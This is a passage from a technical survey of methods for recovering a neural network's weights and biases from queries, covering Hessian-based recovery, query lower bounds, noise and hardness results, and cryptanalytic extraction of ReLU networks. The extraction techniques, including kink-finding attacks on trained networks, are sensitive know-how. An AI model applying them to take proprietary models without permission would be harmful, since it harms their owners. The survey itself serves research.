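As before, the investigator estimates Hessians at random points and finds the m-dimensional space of matrices that best fits them. To find rank-one matrices, the earlier method searched over the matrices in this space, while the subspace power method searches over unit vectors u, which have only d entries each. The score of u is the squared Frobenius norm of the projection of u⊗u onto the space. Since u⊗u has norm 1, the score is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if u⊗u lies in the space.

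Each step replaces u by

u + 2γP(u⊗u)u,

rescaled to length one, where P is the projection and γ is the step size. This moves u uphill, because the gradient of the score is 4P(u⊗u)u. In the example with three inputs and four directions, P replaces each off-diagonal entry by the average of all of them. Starting from u = (0.67, 0.67, 0.33) with γ = 2, the next vectors are (0.64, 0.64, 0.43) and (0.62, 0.62, 0.49). The score rises from 0.93 to 0.98 and then 0.99 as u approaches the fourth direction, (0.58, 0.58, 0.58).

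From almost every starting point, the method converges to a local maximum of the score, but that maximum may be false and have a low score. Fornasier and colleagues use an earlier theorem on tensor decomposition to show that exactly 2m local maxima score above a certain threshold, one near each a_i and one near each −a_i. The threshold is a constant times m log²(m)/d², plus five times the error in the estimated space. Under the conditions of their theorem it is at most 1/2, so the algorithm can safely discard any result that scores below 1/2.

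As before, finding every direction takes repeated random starts, about 7,500 successful ones for 1,000 neurons if all directions are equally likely.

### Signs and first estimates of the biases

The investigator now has vectors â_1, ..., â_m that are close to the true directions up to sign. The next step is to measure the second derivative of f at the origin along each of them, which takes only a few queries per direction. Along â_j it is approximately

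σ″(b_1)(â_1·â_j)² + ... + σ″(b_m)(â_m·â_j)².

Every neuron contributes to this sum, but the investigator knows the inner products, so the m measurements give m linear equations for σ″(b_1), ..., σ″(b_m). The equations have a unique solution because the matrices a_i⊗a_i are independent. Inverting σ″ then gives the biases.

In the four-neuron example, let σ be tanh and let the biases be 0.3, 0, 0 and −0.3. The second derivatives along the four directions are about −0.36, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.36. If we attributed each derivative to a single neuron, we would get 0.19 for the first bias and −0.09 for the second. Solving the equations together gives the correct values, 0.3 and 0.

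Third derivatives give the signs in the same way. The third derivative changes sign when a neuron's direction is reversed, but the second does not. On the allowed range of biases, tanh‴ is always negative, so if the equations give a positive value for some neuron, its estimated direction points the wrong way.

### Refining the biases

The last step keeps the directions fixed and adjusts only the biases, using gradient descent on the mean squared error over more than m√d random inputs. As in the convergence proof of Grohs and Trödler, this works when it starts near the correct values and the derivatives of f with respect to the unknowns, here σ′(a_i·x + b_i), are far from linearly dependent.

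Fornasier and colleagues show that they are by expanding σ′ in Hermite polynomials, which suit normally distributed inputs. The degree-r parts for neurons i and j have an overlap proportional to (a_i·a_j)^r, which is tiny for incoherent directions when r is large. From degree 4 upwards, the overlaps between one neuron and all the others add up to at most a constant times m(log(m)/d)², which is small when m log²(m) is small compared with d². The argument would fail if σ′ were a polynomial of degree 3 or less, because it would have no parts of degree 4 or higher.

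Gradient descent cannot correct errors in the directions, so the biases settle only near their true values. If the errors in the directions are random, refinement multiplies the bound on the bias error by roughly √(d/m) + d^(−1/4), ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of inputs and m the number of neurons. With 10,000 inputs and 40,000 neurons, this factor is 0.6. If the errors all point the same way, there is no provable improvement.

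### The theorem and its exponents

The main theorem applies when d is large enough, m is at least d, and C·m log²(m) ≤ d² for a constant C that depends only on σ and b_max. Under these conditions, the algorithm recovers all the directions and biases with high probability, to any desired accuracy and up to the order of the neurons, using O(d·m² log²(m)) queries. Most of the queries are spent computing about m² log(m)/d Hessians, each of which takes roughly d² queries. Another logarithmic factor in the number of queries makes failure unlikely.

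For 1,000 inputs and 2,000 neurons, the formula gives about 230 billion queries, ignoring constant factors. A random universal list of 2P + 1 points would have about 4 million, but we know of no efficient way to compute the network from such a list.

The theorem's limit on the number of neurons is also well below d²/2. Even if C were 1, the condition would allow only about 11,400 neurons for 1,000 inputs, whereas counting equations gives a limit of 499,500.

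The error in each direction is at most a constant times

(m/α)^(1/4) · ε^(1/2),

where ε measures the error in the numerical derivatives. The error in the estimated space of matrices is proportional to √(m/α)·ε, and the error in the directions is at most its square root. Near its peak, the score falls only with the square of the distance, so a small error in the score can hide a much larger error in u.

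According to this formula, the bound doubles if the network has sixteen times as many neurons, and making ε four times smaller compensates for that. However, the theorem applies only if ε is below a constant times

√(d · min(1, α)) / (m^(9/2) log^(3/2)(m)).

This limit falls by a factor of more than 260,000 when the number of neurons grows sixteenfold and the number of inputs stays the same. If the constant is 1, the limit is at most about 2 × 10^(−15) for 1,000 inputs and 2,000 neurons. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, too few to estimate second derivatives that accurately by finite differences. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so the algorithm may work with much less precision than the proof requires.

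Fornasier and colleagues guarantee polynomial running time only for networks in which m grows in proportion to d. For wider networks, they prove that each run converges and that the score separates true directions from false ones. They do not bound how many runs end at false maxima. Separate evidence suggests a computational barrier when m is above d^(3/2).

### Entangled weights in deeper networks

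In a network with two hidden layers, a second-layer neuron receives a weighted sum of first-layer outputs,

y(x) = w_1 σ(a_1·x + b_1) + ... + w_m σ(a_m·x + b_m),

and applies an activation h to it. By the chain rule, the Hessian of h(y(x)) is

h″(y) · v(x)⊗v(x) + h′(y) · [w_1 σ″(a_1·x + b_1) a_1⊗a_1 + ... + w_m σ″(a_m·x + b_m) a_m⊗a_m],

where v(x) is the gradient of y:

v(x) = w_1 σ′(a_1·x + b_1) a_1 + ... + w_m σ′(a_m·x + b_m) a_m.

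The Hessian is again a mixture of rank-one matrices. Some come from the first-layer directions, and each second-layer neuron adds one made from its vector v(x). In their 2019 paper on two hidden layers, Fornasier and colleagues call the vectors v(x) entangled weights, because they combine the weights of both layers. In deeper networks, an entangled weight is a product of the weights of successive layers, with the slopes of the activations in between.

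Unlike the first-layer directions, v(x) changes with x. Suppose a second-layer neuron receives tanh(x_1) + tanh(x_2). At the origin both slopes are 1, so v = (1, 1). At (1, 0) the first slope is 0.42, so v = (0.42, 1), about 22 degrees away from its direction at the origin. Hessians at widely separated points therefore do not lie in one small space of matrices. The solution is to take all the Hessians near a single point x*, where the entangled weights hardly change. At (0.01, 0), for example, v is still (0.9999, 1).

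*Stable Recovery of Entangled Weights* extends this to any number of layers and proves that the space can be estimated stably. If the queries lie on a sphere of radius R around x*, the error bound has one part from the numerical derivatives and another proportional to R. But R should not be too small, because the Hessians are then nearly identical and α becomes small.

The paper also proves that the subspace power method recovers the entangled weights from this space, up to length and sign. This part assumes that, after rescaling to length one, the vectors v_1, ..., v_m from all layers together satisfy

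(1 − ν)|x|² ≤ (v_1·x)² + ... + (v_m·x)² ≤ (1 + ν)|x|²

for every x, with ν below about 0.24. Adding up this condition over d perpendicular unit vectors x shows that m is at most (1 + ν)d. The theorem therefore covers at most about 1.24 neurons per input, counting every layer including the outputs, which is far fewer than the 2025 theorem allows for a single wide layer.

### From entangled weights to the network

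Entangled weights determine most of the network if no layer is wider than the one before it, starting with the inputs, and the entangled weights within each layer are linearly independent. With two layers, there is then only one way to write v(x*) as a combination of a_1, ..., a_m. The coefficients are w_i σ′(a_i·x* + b_i), so dividing by the slopes gives the second-layer weights. The slopes depend on the unknown biases, and the lengths and signs of the entangled weights are also unknown, but these unknowns are relatively few. For example, a network with 50 inputs and layers of 50, 40 and 10 neurons has 5,000 parameters, but only 250 numbers remain to be found once the entangled weights are known.

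Two steps of this reconstruction have no proof. The first is deciding which layer each vector belongs to, since the space of matrices does not contain this information. To find the first layer, *Stable Recovery of Entangled Weights* compares the vectors with Hessians at points far from x*, where first-layer directions still appear but the other entangled weights have changed. To find the last layer, the method leaves out one output at a time and checks which vector disappears from the space. Any vectors left over belong to the layers in between, so the assignment is complete only for networks with up to three layers, counting the output layer. The method also requires knowing how many neurons each layer has. The 2019 paper instead tested whether the gradient of f fades along the line x = tv as t grows, and described its reasoning as "semi-heuristic".

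The second unproven step is fitting the remaining scales and biases by gradient descent. This worked consistently in the experiments, but there is no proof that it converges to the correct values. The 2025 paper proves convergence for the biases of a shallow network and leaves complete guarantees for deep networks with biases to future work.

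## Lower bounds, noise and hardness

The recovery theorems all exclude some networks, for example by requiring incoherent weights or a large enough α. Such conditions are unavoidable because some networks, even some with a single neuron, require an infeasible number of queries whatever the query strategy.

### One neuron can take exponentially many queries

The ReLU neuron f(x) = σ(a·x − 1/2) has a weight vector a of length one and takes inputs from the unit ball. Like the earlier neuron with a cubic profile, it is zero on the unit sphere outside a small cap around a. In dimension d = 100, a standard bound, e^(−d/8), shows that the cap covers less than 4 in a million of the sphere's area, and the actual fraction is about 1 in 20 million.

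Suppose the investigator knows this formula except for a. Every answer is zero until a query lands in the cap, so the answers don't help the investigator choose the next query. With 100 inputs, a zero at x rules out only the directions with a·x > 1/2, at most 1 in 20 million of all directions. After 10 million queries, at least about half of the directions are still possible. Ruling out every direction takes at least about 20 million queries with 100 inputs and about 5 × 10^13 with 200.

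*Entropy and sampling numbers of classes of ridge functions* (Mayer, Ullrich and Vybíral, 2013) proves a general version for ridge functions on the unit ball. The proof uses profiles that are zero except near the maximum, where they rise as steeply as the assumed smoothness allows. If the smoothness condition only limits the slope, the profile is a shifted ReLU. If every query returns zero, an algorithm must give the same answer for f and −f, so its error on one of them is at least the height of f. The worst-case error therefore stays above a fixed constant until the number of queries reaches 2^(d−1), which is about 6 × 10^29 for d = 100 inputs.

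Mayer and colleagues also ask how many bits it takes to specify a ridge function to a given accuracy. Beyond about d log d bits, the accuracy improves as fast as it does for functions of one variable. Point queries can be a very slow way to find a ridge function even though it has a short description, so the difficulty is not due to the number of possible ridge functions.

The problem becomes easy if the profile has a slope of at least some known κ > 0 at zero, because d + 1 queries near the origin then give the direction a. After that, the error shrinks as fast as it would for a function of one variable. Fewer than d queries are useless even in this case, because a could be perpendicular to all of them.

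The range of allowed inputs also matters. The method of Cohen and his co-authors, which queries along the diagonal, works on the cube of inputs between 0 and 1. With 100 inputs and a = (1, 0, ..., 0), the diagonal of the cube ends at (1, ..., 1), where a·x = 1, so the queries cover the whole profile. Inside the unit ball, the diagonal ends at (0.1, ..., 0.1), where a·x is only 0.1. If the profile is zero up to 1/2, every query on that diagonal returns zero. Mayer and colleagues remark that it is surprising that a larger domain can make a function easier to approximate.

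### Narrow bumps in ReLU networks with two hidden layers

A ReLU network with two hidden layers can be zero everywhere except in a tiny cube. For each input, three neurons in the first layer form a triangular hat of height 1. A neuron in the second layer then computes

σ(hat_1(x_1) + ... + hat_d(x_d) − (d − 1)),

which is positive only if every hat is positive. A shallow ReLU network with two or more inputs cannot do this, because each of its kinks runs along an entire flat surface.

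Bounded weights limit the network's slopes, so a narrower bump has to be lower. With slopes of at most C, a bump of height ε can be as narrow as about ε/C, and roughly (C/ε)^d such bumps fit side by side in the unit cube. An investigator who makes far fewer queries than this will miss some of these locations, and cannot tell a function with a bump at one of them from the zero function.

Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, used bumps to study functions that ReLU networks approximate well. If nothing else is known about such a function, guaranteeing an error of at most ε at every input takes at least on the order of ε^(−d) queries. This holds however quickly the approximation improves as the networks grow, provided they may have at least two hidden layers.

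Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, turned this into an explicit bound for networks of a given size. Suppose a network has L − 1 hidden layers of width 3d, where L is at least 3, and weights between −c and c. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1/1024 at every input then takes at least

2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L − 2))

queries. With 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 30 neurons and weights between −1 and 1, this is about 6 × 10^17 queries for a network with 1,291 parameters. The bound also covers methods that choose each query in light of earlier answers or at random.

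Berner and colleagues prove an upper bound of the same form, a constant to the power d times ε^(−d). Their crude method queries a fine grid and fills in the rest from nearby values, which works for any function with bounded slopes. So in the worst case, knowing that f is a network adds surprisingly little to knowing how steep f can be. The constants in the two bounds differ, and Berner and colleagues think neither is optimal.

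Missing a narrow bump hardly changes the average error, however, because the bump covers so few inputs. The number of random samples sufficient to determine a network to a given average squared error grows only polynomially with the network's size, although computing the network from them may still be slow.

These are worst-case results, and Berner and colleagues leave open whether typical networks are this hard to learn. They found a milder version of the problem when they trained networks to imitate randomly weighted networks with one or three inputs. In one run with 100 samples, the average error was 0.00024 but the largest was 0.0027, because the target had spikes between the sampled points.

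### Rounding and tanh networks

Because tanh networks are analytic, a bump always leaves some trace in the exact values, which is why 2P + 1 random points can identify these networks. Rounding can erase the trace. Take the one-neuron network

f(x) = 1/2 + 1/2 tanh(200 a·x − 120),

where a again has length one and there are 100 inputs from the unit ball. At x = a the output is 1 to within rounding, and wherever a·x is at most 1/2 it is below 5 × 10^(−18). Ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds the tanh to −1 there, so the computed output is exactly zero. This network has 103 parameters, and its exact values at 207 random points determine them. But an investigator who gets rounded values could make 10 million queries and see only zeros.

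*Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026) proves a much stronger result for tanh networks with at least six hidden layers. Its networks first compute a rough bump that is positive on a small cube and negative outside a slightly larger one. Further layers then apply tanh(kt) repeatedly for some k > 1. With k = 2, a value of 0.1 becomes 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, and approaches 0.96, while a value of −0.1 approaches −0.96. Adding 0.96 at the end gives about 1.92 on the small cube and almost zero outside the larger one. With enough layers, the values outside the larger cube fall below any given rounding threshold.

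In one of Grohs and Trödler's examples, the network has 15 inputs, 11 hidden layers of 45 neurons and weights between −2 and 2, and the investigator reads any value below 10^(−69) as zero. Even after 10^71 queries, the worst-case error is at least 0.49. Computers can represent numbers much smaller than 10^(−69), but Grohs and Trödler note that a similar bound holds with a threshold of 10^(−306), for up to 10^13 queries. If the network also adds a constant of ordinary size to its output, double precision keeps only about 16 digits of the sum, so it loses bumps far larger than either threshold.

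An architecture of this size has 21,466 parameters, so exact values at 42,933 random points would identify almost every such network. The two theorems don't contradict each other because they assume different data. For any list of up to 10^71 points, there are two networks whose values differ by at most 2 × 10^(−69) on the list but by about 0.5 somewhere else. If the stability inequality of Grohs and Trödler applies to such a pair, its constant δ is at most about 4 × 10^(−69). The inequality excludes the bump networks themselves because they contain duplicate neurons, but arbitrarily small changes to the weights remove the duplicates and barely change the function.

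A linear number of queries is enough in principle, but the precision required can be impractically high. Hessian-based methods exclude these cases by imposing conditions on α, which fail or become very demanding when a neuron is almost constant over the sampled region.

### Why second differences magnify noise

Even when every neuron is easy to detect, the Hessian methods have to estimate second derivatives from inexact values. Along one input axis, with step h, the estimate is

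[f(x + h) − 2f(x) + f(x − h)]/h²,

where x + h means moving that one input by h. If each value is off by up to r, the errors can add up to 4r in the numerator, and so to 4r/h² in the estimate. With r = 10^(−6) and h = 0.001, the estimate can be off by 4. The second derivative of tanh(t) is never larger than 0.77 in size, so the noise can swamp it completely.

A larger step reduces the noise but adds a truncation error, because the formula treats the curve as a parabola between the three points. This error is at most h²/12 times the largest fourth derivative, which for tanh(t) comes to about 0.34h². Here are both bounds for errors of one millionth in the values:

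| Step h | Error from noise | Truncation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4 | 0.0000003 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00003 | 0.04 |
| 0.03 | 0.0044 | 0.0003 | 0.0047 |
| 0.06 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.0034 | 0.0038 |
| 0.3 | 0.00004 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

For values accurate to a millionth, the best step is about 0.06, which gives a second derivative accurate only to about two thousandths. With the best step, the total error is proportional to the square root of r, so making the derivative ten times more accurate requires values a hundred times more accurate. If an interface rounds its outputs to four decimal places, r is 0.00005 and the best error bound is about 0.0165.

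Repeating a query and averaging the answers helps if the errors are random and independent. Averaging a hundred repetitions reduces the typical error in a value by a factor of ten, and the error in the derivative by a factor of about three if one also adjusts the step. Averaging does not reduce rounding error, which is the same every time.

### Different weights, nearly the same function

As an earlier example showed, small errors in the function values can hide enormous differences in the weights. The problem also arises for two tanh neurons with nearly parallel directions and large, opposite output weights:

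f(x) = (1/h) tanh(x_1 + hx_2) − (1/h) tanh(x_1).

As h shrinks, f approaches x_2 tanh′(x_1), where tanh′ is the derivative of tanh. The output weights are ±1,000 for h = 0.001 and ±10,000 for h = 0.0001, but the two networks' outputs differ by less than 0.0005 when x_2 is between −1 and 1. Both networks are irreducible, so exact values would determine their weights, but values with errors of 0.0005 could not distinguish them.

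The limit, x_2 tanh′(x_1), is not the function of any shallow tanh network, because its poles are of a different kind. Networks of this form can therefore approximate it arbitrarily well only if their weights grow without bound. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, show that this happens whenever a target function has no best approximation among networks of a given size. Under similar conditions, the weights also grow without bound when one fits a network of fixed size to more and more samples. Large weights make the fitting numerically unstable.

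Petersen and colleagues also prove that the problem arises for nearly every activation function. It is enough that σ has bounded slope and is not a straight line, and that the first hidden layer has at least three neurons. There are then networks whose functions shrink to zero everywhere while their steepest slopes grow without bound. For example, the ReLU network

100σ(t + 0.0001) − 200σ(t) + 100σ(t − 0.0001)

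is a hat only 0.01 high with sides of slope 100. A network with small weights cannot have such steep slopes, so every setting of the weights that computes this function includes large ones. Setting all the weights to zero gives almost the same output, but no setting that computes the hat exactly is anywhere near it.

This is consistent with the theorem of Bioli and colleagues, which rules out exploding weights when the functions approach that of an irreducible tanh network of the same size. A smaller network computes the zero function, and no tanh network computes x_2 tanh′(x_1) exactly. Petersen and colleagues show that fixing a bound on the weights makes the set of functions closed and compact, so every continuous target has a best approximation. But a bound of 10,000 on the weights would still allow both of the tanh networks above.

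These ambiguities can also slow training, because gradient descent takes small steps when the error is small, even if the correct weights are far away.

### Computing time and random examples

The lower bounds so far count queries and allow unlimited computing time. Hardness results concern computing time, and nearly all of them rely on an unproved assumption or apply only to certain kinds of algorithm. Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that training certain very small networks is NP-complete, as Berner and colleagues recount. If P ≠ NP, no method can train these networks quickly on every data set.

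NP-hardness alone does not show how long the computation must take. For estimates such as "exponential in the number of inputs", researchers have often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. In October 2026, an AI system at OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Hardness results that rest on the hypothesis therefore no longer have that support. Results that assume only P ≠ NP are unaffected, but they concern worst-case data sets, and an investigator with query access can choose a more convenient one.

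Other results concern random examples. A statistical-query algorithm uses averages of chosen quantities over random inputs, such as f(x)·x, rather than individual examples. Each average is correct to within some tolerance. Passive methods based on Stein's lemma use averages of this kind. Berner and colleagues cite a 2022 theorem by Chen, Gollakota, Klivans and Meka for networks with two hidden ReLU layers of polynomial width. It shows that any statistical-query algorithm for learning these networks needs either more than polynomially many examples or a tolerance smaller than one over any polynomial in d.

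The theorem does not depend on an unproved conjecture, but it covers only algorithms that work from averages, and it assumes that an adversary can choose the errors in the answers. Some versions of gradient descent are not algorithms of this kind.

Shallow ReLU networks also appear to be hard to learn from random examples. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) reports that no polynomial-time algorithm was known for the general case. Some lower bounds applied to algorithms that use only averages of f(x) times some function of x, and others assumed that certain problems are hard on average.

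Chen and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that uses chosen queries and works for every shallow ReLU network. It follows f along a random line, where the slope changes each time a neuron switches on or off. The difference between the gradients on either side of such a change is ±s_i a_i, which isolates one neuron from the sum. Random examples rarely include two points close enough together to measure this difference.

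The difficulty is finding the changes, since some may be extremely close together. Chen and colleagues give the example

σ(t − p) + σ(t − p − w) − σ(2t − 2p − w),

which is zero except for a bump between p and p + w. Earlier methods used binary search, which compares the slopes at the ends and the middle of an interval to decide which half to search next. Here all three slopes are usually zero, so the search has nothing to go on. If w is one millionth, a working binary search would take about 20 steps, but finding the bump takes on the order of a million queries.

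The algorithm therefore divides the line into short, equal intervals and estimates the gradient at the midpoint of each. The differences between these gradients, with matching estimates of the biases, give a set of candidate neurons. Linear regression then finds a combination of the candidates that approximates f. Chen and colleagues prove that a much smaller network can approximate a cluster of neurons too similar to separate, so such clusters do little harm.

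The algorithm returns a network with a small average squared error on normally distributed inputs, but its weights may be quite different from the original ones. Chen and colleagues point out that no bounded number of queries could recover all the weights of an arbitrary network, because two neurons can be arbitrarily similar.

This result is compatible with the neuron that took 20 million queries to find, because the inputs are different. If the 100 coordinates of x each follow a standard normal distribution, x typically has length about 10, and a·x exceeds 1/2 about 31% of the time, so the neuron σ(a·x − 1/2) is easy to find. A neuron with a bias of −10 would almost never switch on, but missing it would barely change the average error.

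Recovering the weights themselves requires further assumptions. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) requires only that the weights of a shallow ReLU network are in general position, which excludes special coincidences. Earlier work required linearly independent directions. The paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for many networks with two hidden layers, including most of those whose first layer has fewer neurons than both the input and the second layer.

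No such method is likely to work for all deeper networks. Berner and colleagues report another result from the 2022 paper, that some ReLU networks of constant depth and polynomial size are hard to learn even with noise-free queries. The result assumes that one of two cryptographic problems is hard. The first, decisional Diffie–Hellman, is to tell certain products of secret exponents from random values without knowing the secrets. The second, learning with errors, is to solve many slightly wrong linear equations in modular arithmetic. Either assumption would imply that P ≠ NP, so proving either is at least as hard as proving P ≠ NP.

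For wide shallow networks with smooth activations and d inputs, the suspected barrier lies between d^(3/2) and d² neurons, or between about 32,000 and a million when d is 1,000. Fornasier and colleagues cite a proof by Mondelli and Montanari that learning the weights of a simple network is as hard as decomposing a tensor built from them. The proof covers random weights, normally distributed random examples and activations of the form c_0 + c_1t + c_3t³. Assuming that no fast algorithm can decompose random tensors much better than the best current methods, Mondelli and Montanari show that no polynomial-time algorithm can predict f in this range better than always guessing its average value.

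Their result does not rule out faster methods when the activation is tanh and the investigator chooses the queries. With their cubic activation, the Hessian is a linear function of x, so the Hessians together span at most d dimensions. They cannot separate more than d neurons, and α is zero. The Hessians of a tanh network can span all m dimensions, which gives the investigator information that the cubic network does not provide. No one has yet proved that the investigator can use this information to recover the weights in polynomial time when m is above d^(3/2).

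## Recovery experiments on planted and trained networks

An algorithm may work far outside the conditions under which anyone can prove that it works. To find out how far, experimenters let the algorithm query a network whose weights they know, then compare the weights it returns with the true ones. In a planted network (or teacher network), the experimenter sets the weights, usually at random. In a trained network, the weights are fitted to data, such as images of handwritten digits. Random weights nearly always satisfy the conditions of the theorems, but trained weights may not.

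### Twenty tanh neurons

Fornasier and colleagues developed a method for networks with no more neurons than inputs, and tested it on planted tanh networks with 20 of each. They drew the biases and output weights at random and controlled how far the neurons' weight directions were from perpendicular to each other. They ran 60 trials for each setting, each with 180 random starts so that the search was very unlikely to miss a direction by bad luck. A trial succeeded if the search found all 20 directions to within 0.05, or about 3 degrees.

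About 20 Hessians, or roughly 4,600 queries, were usually enough for a network with 440 unknown numbers. The bounds in the proof require more than a thousand Hessians even in good cases. The method also worked when the directions were far from perpendicular. The theorem requires r, the distance from the directions to the nearest set of perpendicular unit vectors, to be below about 0.002 here, but the search found every direction almost every time when r was about 3. The largest possible r is 5.6, which occurs when all 20 directions coincide. The search never returned a false direction.

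Fornasier and colleagues then compared the method with gradient descent on ten networks with r = 1. They gave gradient descent the correct biases and output weights, so only the directions were unknown. Gradient descent needed only about 50 function values to reach a low average squared error, but its error at the worst input remained substantial, and its weights never came close to the true ones. The Hessian method needed thousands of values but recovered both the function and the weights.

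The test inputs came from the unit ball, which helps explain this result. In 20 dimensions, a·x typically has a magnitude of about 0.2 there, and tanh is almost straight over that range. The whole network is therefore close to a linear function with 21 parameters, and many different sets of directions share nearly the same linear part. This makes a low average error weak evidence that the weights are right. The comparison used a single step size and 1,000 steps, so it does not prove that gradient descent must fail.

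### A thousand neurons and fifty inputs

In their 2025 paper, Fornasier and colleagues tested the algorithm for wider networks with biases. The largest planted network had 50 inputs and 1,000 tanh neurons, with random directions and with biases between −0.5 and 0.5. The algorithm recovered every weight and bias in all ten runs. Each run took less than five minutes on one graphics processor, including at most 112 seconds to find the directions.

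This network is far outside the range of the theorem, which requires C·m log²(m) to be at most d². Even with C = 1, the left side is about 48,000 and the right side is 2,500. The network also has more than d^(3/2) ≈ 354 neurons, and learning from random examples appears to be hard above that level. The numerical derivatives were also much less accurate than the proof requires. Their step of 0.01 can cause an error of about 3 × 10^(−5) in a neuron's second derivative, whereas the theorem would require an accuracy of about 10^(−14) if its unknown constant were 1.

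The algorithm needed a lot of data relative to the network's 51,000 unknown parameters. It estimated about 3,900 Hessians, which takes at least five million queries, and used another 2.5 million random inputs to refine the biases. Recovery was less accurate for small networks with d inputs and 2d²/5 neurons, which are closer to the limit of d(d − 1)/2 neurons for methods based on Hessians. With 10 inputs, for example, the network has 40 neurons and the limit is 45.

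For comparison, Fornasier and colleagues trained a network of the same size by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. Eight minutes of training worked well when there were few neurons. For 50 inputs, they also tried 50 minutes of training with several step sizes. This helped in some cases, but they found no setting that worked for 1,000 neurons. They had made this task easier by planting biases closer to zero, where training started.

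A better setting may exist. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the Hessian method chooses its queries and uses a different algorithm to process the answers. Tests on networks with at most 50 inputs don't show how the running time grows. False maxima could become a serious problem in larger networks.

*Stable Recovery of Entangled Weights* reports similar results for planted tanh networks with two to five layers and up to 1,500 neurons. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the search usually found all the entangled weights when there were fewer than about 1,000 neurons, though the theorem covers only about 124. The practical limit was roughly the number of inputs times the number of outputs, probably because each output supplies its own Hessians.

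Most of these tests computed the Hessians from the network's formula rather than from queries, though using finite differences instead reportedly changed the results little. Tests of the complete method did use finite differences, and the method's errors were much smaller than those of stochastic gradient descent. For networks with more than three layers, however, the experimenters had to specify which layer each vector belonged to.

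### Using the kinks of a ReLU network

Methods based on Hessians do not work for ReLU networks, so the investigator uses the kinks instead. Take the one-neuron network

f(x) = 2σ(x_1 + 3x_2 − 1) + 0.5,

where σ is ReLU. Along the line x = (t, 0), its value is 0.5 at t = −1 and t = 0, 2.5 at t = 2, and 4.5 at t = 3. The slope changes from 0 to 2, so there is a kink in between. Extending the two straight pieces until they meet puts the kink at t = 1, so the point p = (1, 0) lies on it.

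The next step is to find the neuron's direction. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) uses the second difference

[f(p + εv) + f(p − εv) − 2f(p)]/ε,

where v is the direction of the step and ε its size. This compares the slopes on the two sides of the kink. For a shallow network it equals s|a·v|, because the neuron is on for only one of the two steps. In the example:

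| Step direction v | Second difference at (1, 0) |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 8 |

The first two values show that the components of a have sizes in the ratio 1 to 3. The third shows that they have the same sign, since it would be 4 if their signs were opposite. So a is (1, 3), up to length and sign. If we choose a = (1, 3), the output weight must be 2, and the kink passes through (1, 0) only if b = −1.

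We must still determine which side of the kink the neuron is active on. The reversed neuron 2σ(−x_1 − 3x_2 + 1) has the same kink and the same second differences, but its gradient at the origin is (−2, −6). Since f is flat there, the original orientation is correct, and f(0, 0) gives c = 0.5.

The same calculation works when there are other neurons, provided that none of their kinks lies within the step, because they are then linear near p and cancel out of the second difference. Rounding affects the result less than it affects a Hessian, because the formula divides by ε instead of ε². If the values are off by up to one millionth and the step is 0.01, the result is off by at most 0.0004, compared with 0.04 for a second derivative.

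Fixing the orientations is harder with many neurons. At any point, the gradient is the sum of the vectors s_k a_k for the neurons that are on. If the directions are linearly independent, this sum determines which neurons are on. Otherwise, the investigator may have to try up to 2^m combinations.

Binary search can miss kinks that are close together, but *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that exact values are enough to find every kink along a line if the investigator knows how many there are. The search covers longer and longer intervals with finer and finer grids until it has found that many. With probability one, this takes finitely many queries, but bounding the number in advance requires knowing how far away the kinks are and how closely they are spaced.

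### Results for ReLU networks

In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), Rolnick and Körding used kinks to recover networks with several layers. Their algorithm finds kinks along long random lines, looks for more kink points near each one, and fits a flat surface through them. If the surface continues far away without bending, the neuron that produces the kink is in the first layer. For a neuron in a later layer, how much the surface bends at an earlier neuron's kink gives the weight between the two neurons.

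Rolnick and Körding tested the algorithm on networks with random weights and on two kinds of trained network. Some had learned to recognize the 784-pixel handwritten digits in MNIST, and others had memorized arbitrary labels for 1,000 random points. The algorithm recovered the first layer very accurately in networks with two or more hidden layers, and the number of queries grew in proportion to the number of neurons in that layer.

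Rolnick and Körding's method sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights in second layers. Some of these weights can't be recovered, because if a later neuron is off whenever an earlier one is on, a small change to the weight between them doesn't affect the output. Rolnick and Körding warn that a network's owner could defeat the method by adding noise to the outputs.

Cryptographers took up the problem because ReLU networks resemble ciphers, which also alternate linear and nonlinear steps. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) recounts the main results. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues recovered a 100,000-parameter network trained on MNIST. They needed about three million queries, or 30 per parameter, and less than an hour of computing. But their method for finding the signs took time that grew exponentially with the number of neurons.

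In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues reported a polynomial-time method for recovering the signs. They tested it on a trained network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and 1.2 million parameters, but assumed the weights were already known up to sign. Foerster and colleagues then found that recovering the weights up to sign was the main obstacle, because in practice it failed beyond the third layer.

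Liu and colleagues identify two reasons for the failure. At any one kink of a deep neuron, only the neurons that are on in the previous layer affect the output, so each kink gives only part of the weight vector. Combining several kinks may still leave too few independent equations. The earlier method could also wrongly assign a kink from a deeper layer to the layer being recovered.

With both problems addressed, Liu and colleagues recovered almost all the weights of trained networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. The recovered networks matched the originals to within 0.036% on 73% of the input space. The MNIST network has only about 6,800 parameters, so the advance is more in depth than in size.

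These attacks assume that the investigator knows the architecture, can query any input, and receives the raw outputs in 64-bit arithmetic. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* drops the assumption that the architecture is known.

### Training larger networks and clustering their neurons
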